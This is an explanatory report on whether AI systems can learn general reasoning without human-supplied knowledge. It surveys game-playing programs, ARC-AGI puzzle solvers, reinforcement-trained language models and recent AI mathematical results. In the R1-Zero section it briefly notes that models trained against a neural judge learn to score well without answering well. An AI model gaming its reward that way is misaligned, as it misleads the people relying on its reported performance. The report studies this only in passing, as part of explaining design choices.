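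Marcus's best point is about the tree search, and DeepMind's own figures support it. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network had a rating of only 3,055 when it played without search. A 200-point lead means that a player should score about 76% against an opponent, so the network alone would almost never beat the full system. The search also produced the moves that the network learned to imitate, so this training method wouldn't have worked without it.

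Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which was closer to a blank slate. He suspected that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra built-in structure. This is plausible, but it rests on a guess, because DeepMind never reported testing the Atari program on Go.

Marcus also objected that each trained copy could play only one game on one size of board. A person who knows Go can also say whether a position is symmetrical, or try to lose territory on purpose. Later research found gaps in how well such programs play Go itself. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program that also learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise played Go badly. It won by causing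 KataGo to make serious mistakes, mostly failing to protect a large ring of its own stones. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help. Self-play gives a program a vast amount of experience, but only of situations that arise in games against copies of itself.

### MuZero learns the rules it plans with

One way to test Marcus's argument is to remove a built-in part and see whether the system still works. DeepMind did this with the rules of the game. AlphaZero looks ahead using a perfect simulator, which gives the legal moves in any imagined position, the board after each move, and whether the game is over. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2020, has to learn a substitute for this simulator.

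MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the current position into an internal summary, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a summary and a possible move, and predicts the next summary and any immediate reward. The third takes a summary and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for real positions. The tree search runs entirely on these predicted summaries.

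Each training example is a position from an earlier game and the five moves that followed. The network predicts what happens after each move, and training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the actual rewards, the eventual result and the moves that the search rated highest. The summaries don't have to contain enough information to redraw the board, so they can omit anything that has no effect on play.

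MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Its median score on them, measured from the level of random play, was about 20 times that of a human tester. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play.

MuZero could therefore plan without built-in rules, even in chess, which reduces what programmers have to supply. But it still had a lot of help. The game software enforced the rules during play, reported the results and listed the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions MuZero searched while planning. For board games, the network received the pieces already laid out on a grid. People also supplied the tree search and convolution, and MuZero learned each game separately from new random weights. Marcus's objection about built-in search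 therefore still applies to MuZero, though his objection about built-in game rules does not.

### What the ARC-AGI tests require

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. None of these programs would do very well by that definition, because they needed so much practice. He published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure something closer to intelligence in this sense. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. One rule is to extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. Another is to shrink the large object and give it the colour of the dots scattered around it. Every cell of the answer has to be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

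ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but has harder rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes its yearly contest, which has 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 240 hidden ones. Programs must solve the hidden puzzles offline within twelve hours, on four fairly small graphics chips. People with no training can solve every puzzle in the set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest.

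ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it takes.

Chollet chose puzzles that need little beyond core knowledge so that the comparison between people and machines would be fair. A network with random weights starts without even that knowledge. Researchers have tried building some of it into the network, having the network learn some from practice puzzles, and having it learn the knowledge from human text before it sees any puzzles.

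### CompressARC learns from a single puzzle

The system with the least experience of any kind is CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. For each puzzle, it starts with 76,000 random weights and trains only on that puzzle, with no pretraining and no learning from the practice puzzles.

The idea is to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything at all in the space for the missing answer. An example shows why this can produce the right rule. A 10 by 10 grid in ten colours takes about 332 binary digits to store. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs of such grids, and the program already contains the first grid of each pair. Storing the three second grids outright takes about 1,000 digits. If instructions for "move every object one cell to the right" take 100 digits, a program that uses them saves about 900. The program can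 print anything in the space for the missing answer, but applying the same instructions again adds almost no length, while doing something different would need more instructions. The shortest program therefore fills the space by applying the same rule.

This is the same preference for short programs that Solomonoff's predictor has, and finding the very shortest one is just as infeasible. Liao and Gu use a network as a stand-in. It takes in random noise and turns it into a full set of grids, including the unknown one. To get from there to an exact copy of the puzzle, you would need a record of how to adjust the noise and a list of corrections to the known grids. Training changes the weights and the noise to make

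information in the adjusted noise + corrections to the known grids

as small as possible. After 2,000 steps, which take about 20 minutes, the network's answer is whatever it prints in the empty space.

Liao and Gu followed this process on one puzzle, in which light blue lines divide a grid into boxes and each outer box's colour depends on its side of the grid. After 50 steps, the answers had blue lines in the right places. After 200, the patches of colour stopped at the lines, and after 350, the boxes on each side had the right colours. By the end, 14 of the 18 parts of the noise contained no information. The other four recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is nearly how a person would explain the rule.

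CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, compared with 0.75% for a standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time. CompressARC's result is strong evidence that a network can find an unfamiliar rule from two or three examples without pretraining.

CompressARC is weaker evidence that a learner needs little built in. Liao and Gu say they engineered the network heavily, using the practice puzzles to guide its design. The network treats a puzzle as unchanged when someone rotates it, flips it, swaps its colours or reorders the examples. It has built-in operations for shifting things by one cell and for carrying a value across the grid, and separate storage for facts about rows, columns, colours and directions. A puzzle about colours and directions is much easier for a network that already has a table for them. In Marcus's terms, CompressARC reduces experience to one puzzle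 by making the innate representations (r) very elaborate.

The network's design also matters more than the talk of short programs suggests. The length that training minimises leaves out the network's 76,000 weights. Even at one binary digit each, the weights would take up more space than the puzzle, since seven known grids of the largest size contain about 21,000 binary digits. The network therefore isn't literally a short description of the puzzle. Its design makes sensible rules easy to express, and this must be part of what keeps it from memorising the examples.

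The method also does much worse on harder puzzles. It can extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, puts the method's score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%.

### The Tiny Recursive Model and its labels

A network can instead learn from many puzzles. The best-known example is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*. It has 7 million weights in two layers, and it makes up for its small size by applying the same layers repeatedly.

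TRM keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, which are lists of numbers. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes, and then uses the notes to update the answer. It does this three times in a round and can run up to 16 rounds, so the same two layers may run 336 times. Training compares the answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns both to produce an answer and to improve a poor one.

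TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Several pretrained language models from 2025 scored lower, including DeepSeek's R1 at 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0% and 4.9%. A version of TRM also solved 87% of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 of them, while R1 and two other language models solved none.

That Sudoku result came from a variant whose layers have a fixed pattern of connections between cells. The same variant scored 0% on large mazes. The variant that did best on mazes scored 85% on them but only 75% on Sudoku. So even these small networks aren't general learners, and someone has to choose a design that suits the task.

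In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined how much of TRM's score on that benchmark comes from reasoning. They ran a trained copy that the ARC Prize foundation had released on 400 puzzles, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| One attempt instead of a vote over 1,000 versions of the puzzle | 29.25% |
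| A blank or random puzzle label | 0% |
| Answer taken after the first cycle of updates | 38.25% |

For the vote, the system makes up to 1,000 altered versions, or augmentations, of each puzzle by rotating it, reflecting it, moving it or changing its colours. It solves each version, reverses the changes and picks the most common answer. Voting this way added nearly 11 percentage points. The system is also trained on altered versions. This works because someone knew that such changes leave the puzzle's rule intact. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the same kind of knowledge about the Go board.

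During training, TRM learns a separate label of 512 numbers for each version of each puzzle. To produce an answer, it receives the new grid and the label, but not the example pairs. Only the label identifies which rule to apply, so it isn't surprising that TRM solved nothing without the right one. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label works like a key that retrieves a program for the puzzle, and that the small network runs the program.

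The network never trains on the answers to the test grids, so this isn't cheating. But TRM can't solve a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples to learn a label. The figure of 7 million weights also excludes the labels. ARC-AGI-1 has 800 puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau added 160 from a related collection. With up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle and 512 numbers per version, the labels could contain about 490 million numbers.

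The copy that Roye-Azar and colleagues studied also gained little from repeated updates, reaching over 94% of its final score after one cycle. Repetition may still matter during training. Training the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an earlier and larger network of the same kind, to correct its answer over several rounds raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%.

### Progress without pretraining

Other small networks have since done somewhat better. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports improved scores for a simplified TRM, and higher scores for URM, a network that is twice as deep and trains for twice as long.

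| Network | Trained on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | about 4% |
| HRM | Practice and test puzzles | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | Practice and test puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Practice and test puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Simplified TRM | Practice and test puzzles | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM (one attempt, not two) | Practice and test puzzles | 53.8% | 16.0% |

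("Test puzzles" here means their example pairs, without the answers.)

Scores of this size on ARC-AGI-1 don't show much general reasoning. A program that learned nothing and only tried combinations of human-written rules scored 40% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When researchers trained HRM on the test puzzles alone, it got 31%. So it seems to have learned most of what it needed from each puzzle's own examples, and the hundreds of practice puzzles added only about nine points. A learner acquiring a general ability to solve puzzles should have gained more from practice.

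ARC-AGI-2 is harder to solve by trying combinations, but built-in knowledge helps there too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wrote AlexNot, a program with no neural network. They gave it pattern detectors for core knowledge and had it search for short programs that explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, more than TRM, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

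In the best result without pretraining, mentioned in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a network with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest used a pretrained language model and scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, but a network without pretraining has at least matched the best pretrained entry of a year earlier.

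This result deserves more attention than it has had, though its importance depends on what the network trained on, which Faisal doesn't report. If people wrote a program to generate the practice puzzles, the network could have benefited from their knowledge of what makes a good puzzle. Such programs aren't easy to write well, however. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules and trained a small pretrained model further on them. These puzzles didn't improve its score, but 1,920 real puzzle records did.

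### Models that start with human text

Pretrained models have improved much faster. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In the other, which uses features that OpenAI built for the model, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories. For a person, the standard setup would be like losing their memory after every move and having only a notebook to rely on. OpenAI had complained about this memory limit in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows an earlier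 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup.

The setup matters a lot, but it can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the extra memory. With that memory, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

GPT-6 Astra, with the extra memory, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had calculated the median for each level by testing about 500 members of the public. It had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, because even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. The result matters because learning from little experience is the core of Chollet's definition.

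The model's records also look like reasoning. In one game it wrote notes in its own shorthand, listing the lengths of various mechanisms and the order in which to change them. In a separate test where it could run code, it began a maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and patrolling guards, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Forming a theory of an unfamiliar game, checking it and using it to plan is close to what this report means by general reasoning, although these games are small and follow fixed rules. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

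GPT-6 Astra also didn't learn from scratch. It started with an enormous amount of human writing, including explanations of mazes, patrols and how to test a hypothesis. Counting actions measures only the experience a model needs inside a game and leaves out what it had before the game began. People also start with a lot from evolution and childhood, but that doesn't include a collection of worked solutions.

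The newest models have continued the trend. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the extra memory and 70.3% in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

### Did the 2026 winners use pretrained models?

The ARC Prize foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 by solving 91.25% of the private puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. All of these systems ran offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't use a large commercial model.

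A winner that had started from random weights would change this section's argument. Faisal doesn't report which models the winners used, but other evidence suggests that they were pretrained. Tufa Labs' entry for an earlier prize in June used a small open-source language model, according to ARC Prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a pretrained model, and scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. Nguyen and Trinh used pretrained Qwen models too. A winner without pretraining would also have been big news, and Faisal singles out the 76-million-weight network for having trained from scratch.

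Pretraining alone doesn't explain the top scores. Nguyen and Trinh got only 56.67% from the same Qwen model that Frieder used. In Frieder's system, several copies of the model write and test programs for a puzzle, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the model keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas while its weights stay fixed. Frieder credits the scores to the combination of many such choices.

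On the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, the network trained from scratch scored 35.69% and Frieder's system scored 87.22%. So far, the systems that have come closest to general reasoning are the ones that inherited the most from people. The gap may narrow, since very few people work on systems trained from scratch.

| System | What people supplied | What it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go, board symmetries, convolution, tree search | Which moves and positions are good | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
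| AlphaZero | Rules of each game, convolution, tree search | The same, separately for each game | 155 wins and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| MuZero | Legal moves, results, convolution, tree search | The same, plus a model of what each move does | Matched or beat AlphaZero |
| CompressARC | Puzzle symmetries, grid operations, one puzzle | The rule of that puzzle | 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| TRM | Practice puzzles with answers, altered versions of each | A label for each puzzle and a network that applies it | 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
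| AlexNot | Hand-written core knowledge, a search method | A short program for each puzzle | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Frieder's system | A model pretrained on human text, tools for writing and testing programs | Rules of new puzzles and games, kept in files | 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Human text on a vast scale, further training | How to explore and plan in unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |

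## Language models that learn reasoning without human solutions

The models that did best on ARC-AGI were first trained on human text, but they may not have learned all of their reasoning by imitating people. Since 2025, many developers have trained language models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a problem and a program checks the final answer, but nobody shows the model how to solve it. This stage is from scratch only in the sense that it uses no human solutions. How strongly it supports the claim that machines can learn general reasoning from scratch depends on what the model could already do beforehand.

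### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Developers had usually taught a pretrained model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human solutions would keep the model from finding better methods.

Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights. It had learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. They did not grade the reasoning itself.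 They decided against using a second neural network as a judge, because a model trained for long enough against such a judge tends to learn ways to score well without answering well.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, called GRPO, gave each answer a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

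Training then made the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. (The method also limits how far each update can move the model.)

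Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's score.

The model also wrote much longer answers. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one algebra problem, a partly trained version stopped, wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started over. Nobody had shown it examples of this during reinforcement learning, but the engineers partly influenced the timing. "Wait" became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer, which they say caused a jump in both length and accuracy.

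### What R1-Zero started with

DeepSeek trained R1 from a pretrained model, though the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that it started from a randomly initialised network. R1's results therefore don't show what a network can learn without pretraining. Guo and colleagues, who developed R1, write that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning. They think this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

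Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether R1-Zero's behavior came from those answers, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the same AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version trained to follow instructions. So a model can improve through reinforcement learning without having been trained on another reasoning model's output, although Qwen2-Math-7B had still been trained on human mathematics.

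The starting model made a large difference. In early trials with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on AIME problems, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B is no bigger and did improve. Its specialised mathematical training may have helped.

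Turing's limit on how much a pupil can learn from rewards alone gives a rough measure of how much R1-Zero inherited from its earlier training on text. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning (10,400 × 32 × 16). Each answer received two yes-or-no rewards, so the rewards supplied at most 11 million bits. The model had already been trained on over a million tokens of text for each of those bits.

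R1-Zero may still have learned a lot from its rewards. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the results of games alone, because good play follows entirely from the rules. Much of mathematics follows from axioms in the same way, but the meaning of an English word problem doesn't, so R1-Zero had to learn that from human writing.

### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero also needed people to supply problems with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed that requirement by having one model both set problems and solve them. Every problem concerns a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, the input is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the output is 20. The model can then face any of three tasks:

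- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it. Here 2, 4 would also be right.
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Hidden examples then test it.

Python runs the programs, so no person has to check the answers. As solver, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As setter, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it earns 0 if the solver always fails. A problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns the setter 0.75. The setter therefore earns the most from problems that the solver rarely, but sometimes, gets right, and these get harder as the solver improves.

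Zhao and colleagues supplied one example program, which returns its input, and said the model could have started without it. Training raised the score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model built for programming from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests, although the model had practised only on code. Its average over mathematics and programming was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on 57,000 problems prepared by people. Several models trained on such problems did better on mathematics alone, and the best scored 45.8%.

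The "zero" in the name refers to the data used in this stage. Earlier training had already given the model Python, English and enough mathematics to take the tests. The same procedure gave very different results with different starting models. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights gained 22.8 percentage points in mathematics, while a Llama model with 8 billion weights gained 3.4. If self-set problems were the source of the reasoning, the starting model would probably matter less.

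### Does the training create reasoning or bring it out?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning to test how much the training adds. Their group overlaps with the Absolute Zero team. They gave each model up to k attempts at each problem, in some tests more than a thousand, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k.

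A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. Training can therefore raise the usual score while reducing the number of problems within reach. Here is an invented case with two problems:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
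| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but steadily reduced the share solved within 256 attempts. Six different reinforcement learning methods gave much the same result.

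Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 out of 25 problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. A program is also unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new kinds of reasoning.

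By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its own starting model however many attempts the two were given. Guo and colleagues also found that, at least for a small model, copying methods of reasoning worked better than searching for them through reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after imitating R1.

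Studies of the starting models support the same conclusion. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-weight models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and the Llama model about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the researchers first showed it examples of these habits, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, likewise got better results by first teaching models a varied set of reasoning steps.

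In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues thought the update rule was strengthening behaviors that were already common, such as working through a problem in code. Llama models mostly gained nothing from random rewards, so the result is partly specific to Qwen, which many of the studies in this dispute used.

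By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

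*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training can take a model beyond its starting point if it follows a curriculum. A curriculum could help because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Training on easier problems can improve the model until it occasionally solves harder ones. Lenski's digital organisms needed intermediate rewards for a similar reason.

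The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on each step of an argument from 80% to 99%, without teaching it any new kind of step. Its success rate on a 100-step problem rises from one in five billion attempts to more than one in three (0.8¹⁰⁰ against 0.99¹⁰⁰), so making old steps reliable can put new problems within reach. Real steps aren't independent, but the example shows why a result at 256 attempts on contest problems doesn't show what longer training would do. Whichever side is right, every model in the dispute was first trained on human text.

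### Replacing the human text

Two methods use reinforcement learning during pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before it predicts the next token of a text. *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning according to how much it improves such predictions. Both methods still use human text, so the model still learns from people, though in a different way.

Other researchers have replaced some of the training text with generated data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 164 million tokens of sequences of coloured grids, then pretrained them on ordinary text. In each sequence, a small network with random weights determined each cell's next colour based on its neighbours. This rule differed between sequences, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier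 ones.

The models learned the text up to 1.6 times as fast as models that had started with random weights. The grids even worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of human writing. The effect on reasoning was less consistent:

| Test | Starting from random weights | Starting with grids |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems, 32 attempts | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, 4 attempts | 25.9% | 36.5% |

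On a programming test, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Training models first on nested brackets, a simple formal language, worked about as well on that test when the models had many attempts, perhaps because code also contains many nested brackets.

Lee and colleagues also describe work by Bloem, who trained models on the output of randomly generated networks and found that the models later learned other data faster. Bloem treats this training as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. The idea is that data from many random computations can teach a network to look for patterns of any kind without giving it any information about the world.

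These experiments show that a network can learn something useful for reasoning from data that no person wrote, but they still use human text. The model tested on school mathematics was trained on about 24 times as much mathematical web text as grid data, and then on practice problems. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all the pretraining on artificial data and then add a small amount of text to teach the meanings of words. If a model trained that way could reason well, it would be much stronger evidence that machines can learn reasoning from scratch.

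### Starting from random weights

Nobody has reported getting general reasoning by reinforcement learning from random weights. The main obstacle is that such a network would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. If it chooses among 100,000 tokens and a correct answer in the right format takes five of them, it will produce that answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. R1-Zero made about 5 million attempts in its entire training. Under GRPO, the network would get all 16 attempts at every problem wrong and learn nothing, and a lucky correct answer would teach it only to repeat a guess.

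AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because one player wins a game of Go even when both play randomly. Its designers had also restricted it to legal moves. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes a small grid world where the problem did arise. Rewards were so rare that agents starting from scratch never learned the task, with or without extra "thinking" actions, but pretrained agents did.

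Formal mathematics may offer a way around this. In 2024, Gabriel Poesia and colleagues gave a randomly initialised network only the axioms of a few small areas of mathematics, such as arithmetic and group theory. The network got better at both proposing statements and proving them. The software allowed only well-formed statements, so even an untrained network could propose something to prove. This is much closer to learning from scratch than Absolute Zero, but the theorems were elementary and the system could do nothing else.

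### What models that began with human text can do

Models that started with human text have gone much further. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. When you rotate a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, which is a smaller space that the transformation keeps within itself. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear transformation has an invariant subspace. The problem is whether the same is true in the standard infinite-dimensional space, a Hilbert space, for linear transformations that never stretch anything by more than a fixed factor.

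Claude answered the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces in the negative by constructing a transformation with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the history. Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in more general spaces in the 1980s, but the Hilbert space case remained open. In 2013, two mathematicians announced a proof of the opposite answer and withdrew it within days. Claude's five-page paper builds the transformation as a limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, then shows that any such subspace would lead to a contradiction.

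The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement is the Hilbert space problem and not an easier one (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Anthropic reported that Claude had also raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on this line.

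These results are strong evidence that machines can reason, at least in mathematics. Claude couldn't have copied a proof of the invariant subspace result from its training data, because nobody had one. The conclusion was new and correct, even if the work recombined existing ideas, as most good mathematics does. Mathematics is only one kind of problem, and an unusually easy one to check. But together with the ARC-AGI results, the mathematical results make it very hard to defend the view that machines can only repeat what people have written.

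Claude relied heavily on earlier work for these results. Nine days before it found the proof, it read a construction that OpenAI had published in October for a related, easier problem. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks of the transformation separate, while Claude's construction linked copies of one block by small changes. The zeta result combined several earlier papers by people. Claude's 13-million-line computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had found in the 1990s.

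Human mathematicians also rely on earlier work, so Claude's reliance on it doesn't make its reasoning less real. But we can't learn from the proof whether a learner without that earlier work would have found it. To find out, someone would have to give an untrained network the axioms and a proof checker, as Poesia and colleagues did, and see whether it could develop the centuries of mathematics on which Claude's five-page proof depends.

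## What researchers have believed and invested in

No one has run that experiment on a large scale, and researchers disagree about how it would turn out. Some have bet their careers on an answer, and investors have recently put a billion dollars behind one.

Expert opinion on this question is fairly weak evidence. Experts forecast well when they find out quickly and often whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has ever found out whether a given method leads from random weights to general reasoning, and many of the people with firm views work on the approach they favour. But researchers know about failed attempts that were never published, so an expert's account of what went wrong when they tried something is better evidence than their forecast.

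### McCarthy's child and the 2017 debate

John McCarthy objected to Turing's blank notebook on engineering grounds. In *The Well-Designed Child*, an essay he drafted in the 1990s and published in 2008, he argued that evolution never had to start babies with no assumptions. The world contains lasting objects, but what reaches the senses changes whenever the head turns. A learner that only looked for patterns in its sensations would have to discover the objects behind them, though a robot's designers already know the objects are there. McCarthy wanted to give a robot child whatever would help it learn, whether or not human babies have it, so his case doesn't depend on experiments with babies.

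Marcus took a similar line on October 5, 2017, when he debated Yann LeCun at New York University, with David Chalmers as moderator. He proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start:

- representations of objects
- structured representations, like those in algebra
- operations on variables, so that a rule such as "double x" works for any x
- the distinction between a kind of thing and one example of it
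- ways to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a sense of what an object can be used for
- continuity in space and time
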